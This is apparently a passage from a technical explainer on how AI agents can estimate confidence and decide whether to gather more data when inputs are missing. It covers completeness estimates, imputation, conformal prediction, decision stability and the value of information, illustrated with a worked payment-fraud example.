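All these rules require a list of expected inputs, which a research agent doesn't have. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, includes requests like finding every semiconductor company that meets certain conditions, where the agent gets no signal that its search is complete. The denominator of the completeness score is then unknown, and the agent has to estimate it.

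*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures completeness against a known total. It splits 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research into passages, on average 46 per article and 103 per survey. An agent saw only the opening summary and could make up to 100 searches for the hidden passages. Its completeness was the share of those passages it found. The six models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, were well behind the best models of late 2026.

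GPT-oss-20b did best on the Wikipedia passages, finding 42.5% of them, and the best model on the surveys found 29.2%. The topic mattered far more than the model. GPT-oss-20b found 68% of the Wikipedia passages on cars but 18% of those on biomedicine. Agents did much better when they could see an outline of the article with the missing passages marked, which real searches don't provide. The outline raised Qwen3-235B's completeness from 41.0% to 57.6%.

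In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether models could estimate completeness. They gave each model the summary and a random selection of passages, and asked what share of the document it had. They used half of the 595 selections from Wikipedia to find a margin of error wide enough to cover 90% of a model's mistakes, then added that margin on both sides of the model's estimates for the other half. With this method, a form of conformal prediction, the intervals contained the true share about 90% of the time.

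The margins were very wide. In the table, R² measures the accuracy of the raw estimates. It is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The last column gives the lower end of the interval when a model estimates that it has found everything.

| Model | R² on Wikipedia | Margin | Lower end for an estimate of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.43 | ±0.378 | 62% |
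| GPT-oss-20b | 0.08 | ±0.462 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.13 | ±0.514 | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.53 | ±0.560 | 44% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.38 | ±0.573 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.55 | ±0.742 | 26% |

Four of the six models did worse than always guessing the average. All six estimated too high when the selection was almost empty, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often reported near-complete coverage in those cases. The selections were spread fairly evenly from almost empty to complete, so always guessing one half would have needed a margin of about ±0.45, and only GPT-oss-120b needed a smaller one. Results on the surveys were similar, with margins from ±0.367 to ±0.724.

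Kim and colleagues propose that an agent stop searching once the lower end of its interval reaches the user's target, and they consider the resulting signals usable. With these margins, the rule would rarely be useful. Even for the best model, the lower end could never exceed about 62% of an article, so an agent asked to find 80% would keep searching until its budget ran out.

The 90% coverage may not hold in real searches either. Kim and colleagues chose passages at random, whereas a real agent finds the easy ones first and then stalls. They acknowledge this and did not test the stopping rule during live searches. Stronger models may well give better estimates, but even a perfect estimate of completeness would not be a confidence score, because an agent may have the passage that settles its question after finding 40% of the passages, or still lack it after finding 95%.

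## Probabilities that account for missing values

When a decision depends on a fixed set of fields and there are records of past cases, an agent can call a statistical model to compute the probability of each answer from the available fields. The agent then doesn't have to guess how much a missing field should change its confidence. For the payment with the failed device check, a good method returns 0.90.

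### Filling the gap once

Most prediction software expects a value in every field, so developers often fill a gap with the most likely value or an average. If they fill in a match, the payment scores 0.98, as before. Filling in an average is hardly safer. With a match coded as 1 and a mismatch as 0, the average is 0.85, which a logistic regression (a model that adds up evidence on a log-odds scale) would turn into a probability of about 0.96.

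Both scores are too high because the model treats the filled-in value as an observed one. Ulm University's *Data Quality* also warns that replacing missing values with averages often makes AI forecasts overconfident.

Filling gaps does less harm if the developers train the model on records whose gaps they filled in the same way. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that, with enough such records, a flexible model can learn the right range of outcomes for almost any way of filling the gaps. The proof assumes continuous inputs, such as weight, where a filled-in value rarely equals a real reading and the model can therefore learn to recognise it. The model can't learn to recognise a filled-in category such as "match", however much training data it has, because it looks exactly like a real one.

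### Averaging over several completions

Multiple imputation, the method behind van Buuren's criterion, works like this for a prediction:

1. Estimate from past payments how likely each result of the check is, given the four fields that arrived.
2. Draw a result at random from those probabilities and fill it in.
3. Compute the probability that the completed payment is legitimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and average the probabilities.

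The average approaches 0.90 as the number of draws grows. With 20 draws it would typically be off by about 0.04, and with 500 by about 0.01. For a single yes-or-no field, the agent can skip the draws and compute the weighted average directly. Draws become useful when several missing fields have too many combinations to list.

When several fields are missing, the agent has to draw their values jointly. Suppose the device and billing address checks are both missing, and each would fail in 15% of payments. If the agent draws them separately, both will fail about 2% of the time. If the same payments tend to fail both checks, the true rate could be as high as 15%.

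The meaning of the score also depends on what the agent averages. Approving is the better decision in 85% of the completed copies, so counting each copy as one vote gives 0.85. This score measures the stability of the decision, which Burnett and colleagues estimate directly, rather than the probability that the approval is right.

*Missing Values in Empirical Research* (2026) calls multiple imputation the method of choice in most cases, although it is about estimates from research studies, not predictions for single cases. A prediction is only as good as the probabilities in step 1. If the agent put the chance of a match at 0.95 instead of 0.85, its score would be 0.95. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hossain and Milani (2025) compared several families of imputation methods and say that the calibration of the methods' uncertainty estimates is poorly understood.

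Standard multiple imputation also assumes that values are missing at random. Among payments with the same four fields, a check that timed out must be as likely to hide a mismatch as any other. If fraudsters have learned to block the check, the right score depends on how often they do it:

| Timed-out checks that would have shown a mismatch | Correct score for "legitimate" |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.90 |
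| 30% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.50 |

More draws don't help, because every draw comes from the wrong probabilities. Approving the payment remains the better decision until about 90% of the timeouts involve an undetected mismatch, but the score of 0.90 becomes inaccurate well below that percentage. An agent that can't find out why checks time out could at least report this range.

### Giving the model the missingness pattern

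A model can also learn from incomplete records if its inputs include the mask, which has a yes-or-no entry for whether each field is missing. It might learn that 90% of past payments with a failed check were legitimate, but only 67% of those with no bank statement. Multiple imputation would miss this lower figure if it assumed that the statement was missing at random. Training on the mask requires no assumption about why inputs are missing, but the reasons have to stay the same after training.

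*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (Zaffran, Josse and colleagues, 2024) shows that the mask, the record of which inputs are missing, matters more for estimating uncertainty than for making the best guess. The result is for a numerical outcome that depends linearly on its inputs, with values missing completely at random. If software fills each gap with the value expected from the other inputs, a linear model can make the best possible prediction without the mask. However, its intervals around those predictions have the same average width whichever inputs are missing, even when the most informative one is gone. Filling each gap with one random draw has the same defect. The result applies to models given a single completed copy of the data, so it isn't evidence against averaging over many copies.

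Supplying the mask isn't always enough. In a simulation with ten inputs and 500 training records, Zaffran and colleagues gave the mask to a neural network, and its intervals still barely widened as more inputs went missing.

Using a separate model for each mask, or pattern of missing fields, is the most flexible way to reweight the fields that are present. When the device check is missing, for instance, the billing address may need more weight. But ten fields have 1,024 possible masks, and many will have few or no past records.

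One way to get more data is to train a four-field model on all past payments, ignoring the device check where it is present. That works for an ordinary outage, but not when the fact that a value is missing is itself evidence, as with the missing bank statement.

Kubillus and Obermeier (2026) also argue, in *Missing Something?*, that current methods ignore the uncertainty from missing values and so can give overconfident predictions. They propose a way to include that uncertainty in the confidence score. On four datasets, they report better calibration than competing methods and more robustness to varying amounts of missing data, with no loss of accuracy. The accuracy result is plausible because correcting a score often doesn't change the decision, as when confidence in an approval drops from 0.98 to 0.90.

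### Missingness bias

Removing parts of an input can systematically shift some models' predictions, because the altered input looks unlike anything in the training data. This shift is called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of an image model that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out, the model switches to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

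MCal is a correction that leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw scores for each class. It removes parts of complete inputs, then fits a linear formula so that the adjusted output for each damaged input matches the class the model chose for the complete one. With two classes, the formula has only six numbers to fit. Fitting a separate formula for each share of the input removed works better than using one formula for all of them.

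Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on damaged inputs did, and it did not lower accuracy.

They also found that built-in support for missing values can make the bias worse. XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, accepts blank fields, but on two of the three tabular datasets, leaving fields blank produced more bias than filling them with averages. At each branching point, XGBoost sends blank values down a default branch, which it learns from gaps in the training data. If the training records had few gaps, the default would be close to arbitrary, which may explain the result.

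An agent can show missingness bias even when its probabilities are correct, because the measure compares how often the model predicts each class with and without the missing inputs. The payment agent approves 85% of payments like the one in the example when it has the device check, and all of them when it doesn't. Its missingness bias would be ln(1/0.85), or about 0.16, even though its score of 0.90 is correct. The XGBoost result therefore shows that the mix of predictions shifted, which doesn't prove that the probabilities got worse.

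MCal is trained to predict the model's own decision on the complete input, so its output isn't quite a confidence score either. For the payment, it would move towards 0.85, the stability, rather than 0.90. Fitting the same formula to true outcomes would fix that.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Kim and colleagues used to put margins around estimates of completeness, produces a set of answers instead of a single probability. For a yes-or-no question, the set may contain one answer or both, and for a number it is usually an interval. The user chooses the coverage, which is how often the set should contain the true answer, such as 95% of the time.

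Suppose the payment company holds back 1,100 past payments that it did not use to train its model. All have the same values in the other four fields. The device check is present in 1,000 of them and missing from 100. To get 95% coverage, the company takes three steps:

1. For each held-back payment, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. The technical name is a nonconformity score, but "surprise" will do here.
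2. Sort the surprises and take the 1,046th smallest as the threshold. (95% of 1,101 is 1,045.95, rounded up.)
3. For a new payment, put every answer in the set whose surprise would be no higher than the threshold.

| Device check | True answer | Payments | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | legitimate | 833 | 0.02 |
| Missing | legitimate | 90 | 0.10 |
| Mismatch | fraudulent | 83 | 0.447 |
| Mismatch | legitimate | 67 | 0.553 |
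| Missing | fraudulent | 10 | 0.90 |
| Match | fraudulent | 17 | 0.98 |

The first three rows contain 1,006 payments and the fourth brings the total to 1,073, so the threshold is 0.553. An answer is included in the set if its probability is at least 1 − 0.553 = 0.447. The set contains only "legitimate" after a match and both answers after a mismatch. When the check is missing, the set contains only "legitimate", because fraud has a probability of 0.10.

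The guarantee comes from ranking the payments by surprise. If the new payment comes from the same source as the held-back ones, its surprise is equally likely to take any of the 1,101 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 1,046 is at least 95%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although a poor model tends to produce larger sets.

### Coverage for each missingness pattern

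The guarantee holds on average over all payments. In the example, the set contains the true answer for 1,073 of the 1,100 payments, or 97.5%, which is above the target. It contains the true answer for only 90% of the payments with a missing check, but the higher rate for complete payments makes up for the shortfall.

Zaffran and colleagues proved that imputation preserves average coverage, whatever the reason values are missing, as long as the imputation method treats all records alike. This guarantee does not extend to each mask, or pattern of missing inputs. In a ten-input simulation from *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) imputed the missing values and applied the standard method with a target of 90%. Average coverage was 90.6%, but coverage on the worst of the 1,024 masks was 61.8%. Zaffran and colleagues argue that such differences are unfair because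 a patient whose measurement is missing through bad luck should not get a less reliable interval than everyone else.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each mask. Among the 100 payments with a missing check, the 96th smallest surprise is 0.90. With this as the threshold, the set for such a payment now contains both answers. Both are needed because only 90% of these payments are legitimate and the agent's target is 95%.

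However, few masks will have 100 past records. Zaffran and colleagues get more by deleting values. To calibrate for a missing device check, their exact method removes the check from the 1,000 complete payments and adds those payments to the 100 that already lacked it. The method can use any past record whose missing values are also missing from the new one. It can't use a payment with no billing address, because nobody can restore the address.

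The exact method can run out of records to calibrate with. If each of ten inputs is missing 40% of the time, only 0.6% of records are complete. Out of 250 held-back records, only one or two can then be used to calibrate the interval for a new complete record, while 90% coverage needs at least nine. When Zaffran and colleagues simulated this in 2024, the exact method returned infinitely wide intervals more than half the time.

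The nested method keeps every record. If the new payment has no device check and a past payment has no billing address, the method deletes the past payment's device check and temporarily hides the new payment's billing address, so that both are missing the same fields and can be compared. The resulting intervals are wider because many of the comparisons use less information than the new payment contains.

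The 2024 paper adds a version between the two that can, for example, keep only records with at most two extra gaps. Compared with the nested method, this shortened the intervals by 5.5% when 20% of values were missing and by nearly 9.5% when 40% were. For a 90% target, the proof guarantees only 80% coverage on each mask, but in the simulations the nested methods tended to cover more than 90%.

The methods also helped with real medical data. In 2023, Zaffran and colleagues predicted the platelet levels of 28,855 trauma patients from seven inputs. Standard conformal prediction exceeded its 90% coverage target on average but fell short for patients with complete records, so coverage can be too low even when no values are missing. Both new methods exceeded the target for these patients.

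### Rare patterns and the independence assumption

No method can give useful sets for every mask without assuming something about the data. Zaffran and colleagues proved that if a method guarantees coverage on every mask for every possible source of data, its interval on a given mask must be infinitely wide with probability at least

1 − α − p√(n + 1),

where α is the permitted error rate, p is the share of records with that mask and n is the number of past records. Take 1,000 records, a target of 90% and a mask that occurs once in a thousand records. The bound is 0.9 − 0.001 × √1001, or about 0.87. For a question with a fixed list of answers, each answer would have to be in the set at least 87% of the time, however unlikely it was.

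If a thousand records include only about one with a given mask (pattern of missing values), they aren't enough to rule out that cases with that mask turn out completely differently from the rest. A guarantee that holds for every possible source of data has to allow for that. When a mask is common, the lower bound falls below zero and places no limit on the method.

Zaffran and colleagues show that the problem remains when we assume only that values are missing completely at random, or only that the mask adds no information about the outcome once all the inputs are known. They therefore assume both. In the payment example, this means that outages are equally likely to affect any payment, and that a timeout would not be evidence of fraud to someone who knew all five fields. A complete payment with its device check deleted is then a fair substitute for one whose check failed.

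The missing bank statement breaks the second assumption if fraudsters are less likely to send one than honest people whose other inputs are the same. In simulations, the methods kept their coverage in five settings where values were missing at random and eleven where they were missing not at random. They lost coverage when the mask carried its own information about the outcome, unless the imputation was accurate enough. The second assumption therefore seems to matter more in practice.

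### Weighting the past records

The weighted method of Fan and colleagues is designed for gaps of any kind. It fills the gaps in the held-back records with random draws, then hides the same fields that are missing from the new record. These artificial cases may differ from real ones with the same mask, so the method weights each by how common such a case is among the real ones, divided by how common it is among the artificial ones. It then calculates the threshold from the weighted surprises.

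If fraudsters block the device check so often that half of all timeouts hide a mismatch, about 29% of payments with a real timeout are fraudulent, compared with 10% of the artificial cases. Each fraudulent past payment should therefore get a weight of about 2.9, and each legitimate one a weight of about 0.8.

With the correct weights, the method guarantees coverage on every mask, whatever the missingness mechanism. This is consistent with the hardness result because the correct weights already contain the information about rare masks that the data can't supply. In practice, a classifier estimates the weights, and its errors can reduce coverage. In a simulation with 100 inputs and a 90% target, the weighted method covered about 88%. A faster variant, which uses the weights to choose randomly which records to keep, covered 91%. Both gave somewhat narrower intervals than the nested method.

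The weights may contribute less than the rest of the procedure. When Fan and colleagues left them out in a test with ten inputs, coverage on the worst mask was still about 89%, with intervals of similar width.

Several of the same researchers avoid imputation in a follow-up paper, *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026). They feed incomplete records to decision trees and use the trees' outputs and the mask to set a threshold for each case. One version guarantees coverage over all cases in which a particular field is missing, such as all payments without a device check. Another guarantees it for each full mask that appears in the held-back records. For other masks, the guarantee is only approximate. The first version is probably the most practical for an agent with many fields, because a single field is missing far more often than any exact combination.

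### How an agent can use a prediction set

A confidence score applies to one answer and changes from case to case. With a prediction set, the user fixes the coverage in advance, and the size of the set changes instead. The probability that a particular set contains the right answer can differ from the 95% coverage. With the shared threshold in the payment example, it was 98% after a match and 90% when the check was missing.

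An agent can act when the set contains one answer and seek more information when it contains several. With the threshold for missing checks, the payment agent gets both answers at 95% coverage, so it should wait for the check or pass the payment to a person. At 85% coverage, it would get only "legitimate" and approve the payment. Similarly, an agent estimating a repair bill from an incomplete claim could pay automatically if the whole interval is below its spending limit.

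This rule's weakness is that a set containing both answers to a yes-or-no question is always right and counts towards the coverage. Suppose 500 of 1,000 payments get both answers and the other 500 get one, which is right 450 times. Coverage is 95%, but the agent acts only on the second group and is wrong in 10% of those cases. It should check the accuracy of its one-answer sets separately. It still needs a probability when one kind of mistake costs more than the other, because a set doesn't show how likely each of its answers is.

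## Whether the missing input would change the decision

Neither a probability nor a prediction set shows whether the payment agent would decide differently if the device check arrived. That depends on the stability of the decision, the probability that it would stay the same if the agent knew the missing inputs. For the approval this is 0.85, the probability of a match. In general,

stability = Σ P(z | x) × [the best decision given x and z is the same as the best decision given x],

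where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

If the missing field had been irrelevant, such as the customer's choice of language, confidence would still be 0.90 but stability would be 1. A decision can also be stable when confidence is low. For example, a payment with all five fields and a probability of 0.60 has a stability of 1 because no fields are missing. In this case, an agent told to keep collecting data until its confidence reached 0.90 would never reach that threshold.

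When there are two answers and the agent picks the likelier one, confidence sets a minimum for stability, the chance that the missing input would leave the decision unchanged. Any result that would reverse the decision must leave the current answer with a probability of 0.5 or less. If such results made up more than 20% of the total, the current answer's average probability across all results could not reach 0.90. A confidence of 0.90 therefore implies a stability of at least 0.80, but at a confidence of 0.60 the minimum is only 0.20.

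Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi introduced the "same-decision probability" in 2010. It is the probability that a decision would stay the same if the missing inputs were known. *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) gives two examples of a system that has read two of its four sensors. In the first, the chosen answer has a probability of 0.775 and the same-decision probability is 0.781. In the second, the chosen answer has a probability of 0.599, but the same-decision probability is 1 because the two unread sensors are too weak to reverse the decision. A rule that stops reading sensors once the answer's probability is high enough could stop too early in the first case and continue unnecessarily in the second.

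Exact computation can be slow because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of missing inputs. Chen and colleagues add up the evidence one input at a time and skip the remaining combinations once they can no longer move the total across the threshold. On a chess dataset with 30 missing inputs and 1.6 billion combinations, this took 15.5 seconds, while checking every combination did not finish in 20 minutes.

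### Estimating stability

Burnett and colleagues call stability "hard confidence" and the ordinary probability of being right "soft confidence". They derive both from the distribution of predictions, the probabilities a classifier might give once the missing inputs were known. For the payment, this distribution has two values, 0.98 with a weight of 85% and 0.447 with a weight of 15%. Its average is the confidence, and the share above 0.5 is the stability.

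They compare three ways to estimate the distribution:

1. Fill the gap once, run the classifier and assume some fixed amount of spread around its answer. This is fast, but a filled-in value gets the same spread as a real one.
2. Draw many plausible values for the missing inputs and run the classifier on each completed case, much as in multiple imputation. For images, a diffusion model (an image generator) paints in the missing part.
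3. Train a second model to predict the distribution directly.

In the direct method, developers first train an ordinary classifier on complete examples and record its probabilities. They then hide some inputs in each example and train a second model to predict, from the remaining inputs, how those probabilities are distributed. For payments, the second model would learn from four fields that the classifier gave a probability of 0.98 on the full record in 85% of similar cases and 0.447 in the rest. It does this without generating the missing inputs. Burnett and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true distribution if both models are flexible enough and perfectly trained.

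In the experiments, the second model represents the distribution with a smooth curve called a Dirichlet distribution, which is a poor fit for a single yes-or-no field. A Dirichlet distribution with the same average and variance as the payment's two values would give a stability of about 0.94 instead of 0.85.

### The missing value calibration error

Burnett and colleagues propose the missing value calibration error to test estimates of stability. It works like ECE, but it compares the average estimated stability in each bin with how often the decision stayed the same after the missing inputs were restored.

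Suppose an agent decides on 200 payments without their device checks. It gives 100 decisions a stability of 0.85 and the other 100 a stability of 0.95. When the checks arrive, 80 decisions in the first group and 97 in the second stay the same. The error is

(1/2) × |0.80 − 0.85| + (1/2) × |0.97 − 0.95| = 0.035.

The calculation doesn't use the true answers, so an agent could score perfectly while being wrong every time. Burnett and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

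They first tried the measure on artificial data with two correlated inputs, one of them hidden. Sampling the hidden input from its true distribution gave an error of 0.007. Sampling from a distribution with four times the variance raised the error to 0.077, and using a single sample raised it to 0.138.

### Results on faces and digits

The main experiment used small photographs of celebrities with the top or bottom half hidden. One task was to tell whether the person was smiling. The table averages the results for the two halves. The times per image were measured on a similar task.

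| Method | Accuracy with half the face hidden | Error in stability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation, no spread | 70.5% | 0.263 | 0.5 |
| 1 diffusion sample, no spread | 84.1% | 0.136 | 182 |
| 3 diffusion samples | 85.6% | 0.056 | 547 |
| 30 diffusion samples | 86.4% | 0.016 | 5,465 |
| Direct method | 77.1% | 0.071 | 0.9 |

Mean imputation fills the hidden half with the average of the training images. Because this fill never varies, the method always reports a stability of 1, so its error of 0.263 means that 26.3% of its predictions changed when the hidden half was restored. Using thirty diffusion samples did far better but took an hour and a half per image. The direct method was about 6,000 times faster than diffusion sampling but nine percentage points less accurate.

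The direct method was weakest where the missing input mattered most. With the mouth hidden, it was right 61.4% of the time, compared with 81.0% for thirty diffusion samples and 49.9% for mean imputation. Its error in stability was 0.106, compared with 0.020 for the diffusion samples. It did much better at recognising blond hair, which usually shows in both halves. After Burnett and colleagues adjusted the spread of its predictions on separate images, its error in stability on this task was 0.006, the same as for thirty diffusion samples.

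On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a simple heuristic beat the direct method. Burnett and colleagues divided each image into 16 patches and hid each patch with probability one half. The heuristic, an ordinary classifier trained on these images with a fixed rule for the spread, had an accuracy of 96.9% and a stability error of 0.003. The direct method had an accuracy of 92.7% and a stability error of 0.074, which fell to 0.035 after adjustment. On CIFAR10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the direct method had a lower stability error than the heuristic (0.046 against 0.080) but was slightly less accurate.

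The MNIST result provides little evidence about whether the heuristic can identify the digits whose classification depends on the missing patches. Restoring the patches left about 97% of the classifier's predictions unchanged, so reporting 0.97 for every image would give an error near zero. The new measure shares this weakness with ECE, so it also needs a separate test of ranking.

### When inputs go missing for a different reason

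Burnett and colleagues also trained the direct method on one kind of gap and tested it on others. The task was to recognise the map and stage of a StarCraft game from the positions of its units. The table gives the error in stability, without adjustment.

| Patches hidden in training | Tested with random patches hidden | Tested with mostly occupied patches hidden | Tested with mostly empty patches hidden |
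|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.020 | 0.086 | 0.009 |
| Mostly occupied | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Mostly empty | 0.041 | 0.136 | 0.010 |

The worst result, which also had the lowest accuracy (71.4%), came from training with mostly empty patches hidden and testing with mostly occupied ones hidden. Burnett and colleagues advise developers to train on the kind of gap they expect, or on random gaps if they don't know. Random gaps gave the best average accuracy. But their average error in stability was almost the same as for training with occupied patches hidden (0.038 against 0.040), and their worst error was higher (0.086 against 0.053). Developers who worry about people deliberately blocking the most useful inputs might reasonably choose the harder training, with occupied patches hidden.

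Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024) warn in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* that training on the expected gaps also leaves a model exposed to missingness shift, a change in the pattern of missing inputs between training and use.

Both the direct method and its calibration error require complete records, because the input to be hidden must be known. Burnett and colleagues consider this realistic for a sensor network that usually works, but less so for medical records, where most patients never had most tests. Complete records can also mislead. If half of the payment agent's timed-out checks would have found a mismatch, the true stability of its approval is 0.50. Hiding the check result in payments where it arrived would still give an estimate of 0.85, and the calibration error would not show the problem. To detect it, the company would have to rerun a sample of the failed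 checks.

### A likely change may be worth little

The main objection to using stability to decide what data to collect is that an input may be likely to change the decision, yet the change may not be worth much. Suppose approving a fraudulent payment and declining a legitimate one each cost $1,000. The device check would cut the agent's error rate from 10% to about 8.4%, so its expected loss per payment would fall from $100 to $84.

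The check is therefore worth at most $16, even though it has a 15% chance of reversing the decision. Declining after a mismatch is right only 55% of the time, so the reversal makes the decision slightly more likely to be right.

Suppose a different check would reveal for certain whether the payment was fraudulent. It would reverse the approval only 10% of the time, so the decision would be more stable, at 0.90. But the check would prevent every error and be worth $100. An agent that chose checks by how likely they were to change its decision would choose the wrong one.

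The value of a missing input is the expected loss that knowing it would avoid. Each result that would change the decision adds its probability times the loss the change would avoid. If stability is 1, the value is zero. If stability is lower, the value could be almost anything, depending on the size of the losses.

Chen and colleagues use two hypothetical investments to argue for measuring stability. In both, an investor who did no research would leave the money in the bank and earn $500,000, while free research into the company would raise the expected profit to $1,180,000. The decision to stay with the bank has a stability of 60% in the first case and 99% in the second, where the research has a 1% chance of revealing a company likely to return $70 million. Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious investor might skip the research in the second case.

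That advice makes sense for someone who can't afford research that will probably find nothing, but it is bad advice for an agent that makes thousands of such decisions. If the research costs less than $680,000 each time, the rare successes would more than cover it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an investor who cared only about expected profit would pay for the research.

### Acting, collecting or handing over

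An agent that can estimate its losses should choose the option with the lowest expected loss, including the cost of delay and of people's time. Suppose waiting for the device check costs $5, while human review costs $40 per payment plus an expected loss of $20 because the reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong.

| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Approve now | $100 |
| Decline now | $900 |
| Wait for the check, then approve or decline | $84 + $5 = $89 |
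| Hand the payment over now | $40 + $20 = $60 |
| Wait for the check, approve after a match, hand over after a mismatch | 0.85 × $20 + 0.15 × $60 + $5 = $31 |

The last option is the best. It also shows that an input's value depends on what the agent can do next. The check is worth $16 to an agent that must settle every payment itself. When a reviewer is available, the check is worth $34 ($60 minus $26, before the cost of waiting) because it shows which payments need the reviewer.

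Doctors face a similar choice between withholding treatment, ordering a test and treating at once. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one and, between the two, orders the test and acts on the result.

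The same calculation works for payments without a reviewer. In the example, the device fails to match in 83% of frauds and 7.4% of legitimate payments. If those rates hold at every level of risk, an agent that pays $5 for the check should approve at once when the chance of fraud is below about 9% and decline at once when it is above about 84%. The payment in the example has a 10% chance of fraud, so waiting for the check is only just worthwhile.

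A National Academies Press text on this model describes an exercise test for which the probability of disease would be 0.98 after an abnormal result and 0.76 after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 0.76 would treat after either result, and so has no reason to order the test.

The two thresholds can also make a test look less useful than it is. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) argues that the thresholds treat every test as if it had a fixed yes-or-no cut-off, which leads to too little testing when results are graded. If the device check returned a similarity score, the agent could require a closer match for riskier payments, and the check would be more useful.

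### When one mistake costs more

Suppose that approving a fraud still costs $1,000 but declining a legitimate payment costs only $100. Approving is then the cheaper choice only if the payment is legitimate with a probability above

1,000 / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 0.909.

At 0.90 confidence that the payment is legitimate, the agent should still decline it, because the expected loss is $90 for declining and $100 for approving. The agent's 0.10 confidence that the payment is fraudulent is still correct, since the costs affect which action is better without changing the probability of fraud.

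The device check is now worth about $66, four times as much as before, even though one of the two mistakes costs less. The agent would approve after a match and still decline after a mismatch. With the check, it would let through 17 frauds and turn away 67 honest customers in a thousand payments, for an average loss of $23.70. The stability of the current decision is 0.15, since only a mismatch would leave it unchanged.

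*Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) studies how stability responds to the decision threshold. For the payment, stability changes in jumps. The approval has a stability of 0.85 for any threshold between 0.447 and 0.90. Just above 0.90, the decision becomes "decline" and stability drops to 0.15. Above 0.98, stability rises to 1 because even a match would not get the payment approved. An agent whose probability is close to the threshold should therefore report which decision its stability refers to.

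Burnett and colleagues' formula can give the confidence for a different decision from the one the agent would currently make. They allow for unequal costs by multiplying each answer's probability by the cost of missing that answer, then counting each completed case as a vote for the answer with the larger result. They define hard confidence as the share of votes for the most popular answer. In this example, 85% of the votes are for "legitimate", so the formula gives 0.85. But the agent would currently decline, and it would keep that decision in only 15% of the completed cases. Using the share of votes for the current decision instead gives the correct figure of 0.15.

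### Choosing between several missing inputs

When several inputs are missing, many methods rank them by information gain, the expected fall in entropy. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) analyses a rule that subtracts a penalty for cost from each input's information gain, picks the input with the highest total and stops when no total is positive. The rule doesn't require anyone to specify how bad each mistake would be, which is convenient in a task such as diagnosing 21 conditions. But an input can have positive information gain even when no result could change the decision. In the earlier case where a mismatch lowered the probability only to 0.60, the device check has an information gain of 0.09 bits. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the check would be worth nothing, but the rule would still select it if the penalty were small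 enough.

*Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks* (Choi, Darwiche and Van den Broeck) gives an example in which the most informative input is not the one that most often leads to the same decision as having everything. A conference chair accepts a paper if the probability that it is good is at least 60%, and has time to read either one of two reviews or the area chair's summary of both. The second review is the most informative and the summary the least, but a decision based on the summary matches the decision based on everything for 92% of papers, compared with 90% for either review.

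The summary is also the most valuable of the three, because it slightly reduces the chair's expected loss and neither review can. A bar of 60% implies that the loss from accepting a bad paper is 1.5 times the loss from rejecting a good one. The first review never raises a paper above the bar, and a positive second review raises it exactly to the bar, where accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss.

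An agent that ranks missing inputs one at a time can also stop gathering them too early. If a decision depends on whether two codes match, either code may be useless alone, but both together show whether they match. The agent therefore has to assess the value of getting both.

Learning such plans from past records is hard when those records are incomplete. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which one input shows which of two others determines the answer. Collecting the first input and then the right second one always gives the correct answer, but a shortcut with the same total cost is right only 75% of the time. If the second input is missing at random from more than half of the training records, a method that ignores the mask marking which inputs are missing learns to prefer the shortcut, however many records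 it has.

Training only on complete records avoids this error but discards the rest of the data. With 20 inputs, each missing 10% of the time, only 12% of records are complete. Rezvan and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with a generative model. Across eight common datasets, missing training data mainly hurt the methods that plan several steps ahead, and the generative model often recovered the lost performance.

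## Where a language model's confidence comes from, and its accuracy on complete inputs

An agent that reads letters, search results or web pages has no fixed list of fields and seldom has thousands of similar past cases to learn from. Its confidence usually has to come from the language model that makes the decision. Developers can read the probabilities the model computes, ask it to state its confidence as a number, compare its answers when the same question is repeated, or examine its internal states. These signals often help separate right answers from wrong ones, but few match the model's accuracy without correction, even when the input is complete.

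### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a payment agent prompts the model for a one-word verdict and the model gives "legitimate" a probability of 0.90, that number can serve as a confidence score with almost no extra computation.

When an answer has more than one token, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. Suppose an agent reads a customer's letter to find out when the customer lost a bank card. The model gives "3" a probability of 0.5 and then "March" a probability of 0.8, so the answer "3 March" has a probability of 0.40. This is too low as a confidence score, because the model also gives some probability to "March 3rd", which means the same thing. Long answers also get low scores because they contain many tokens.

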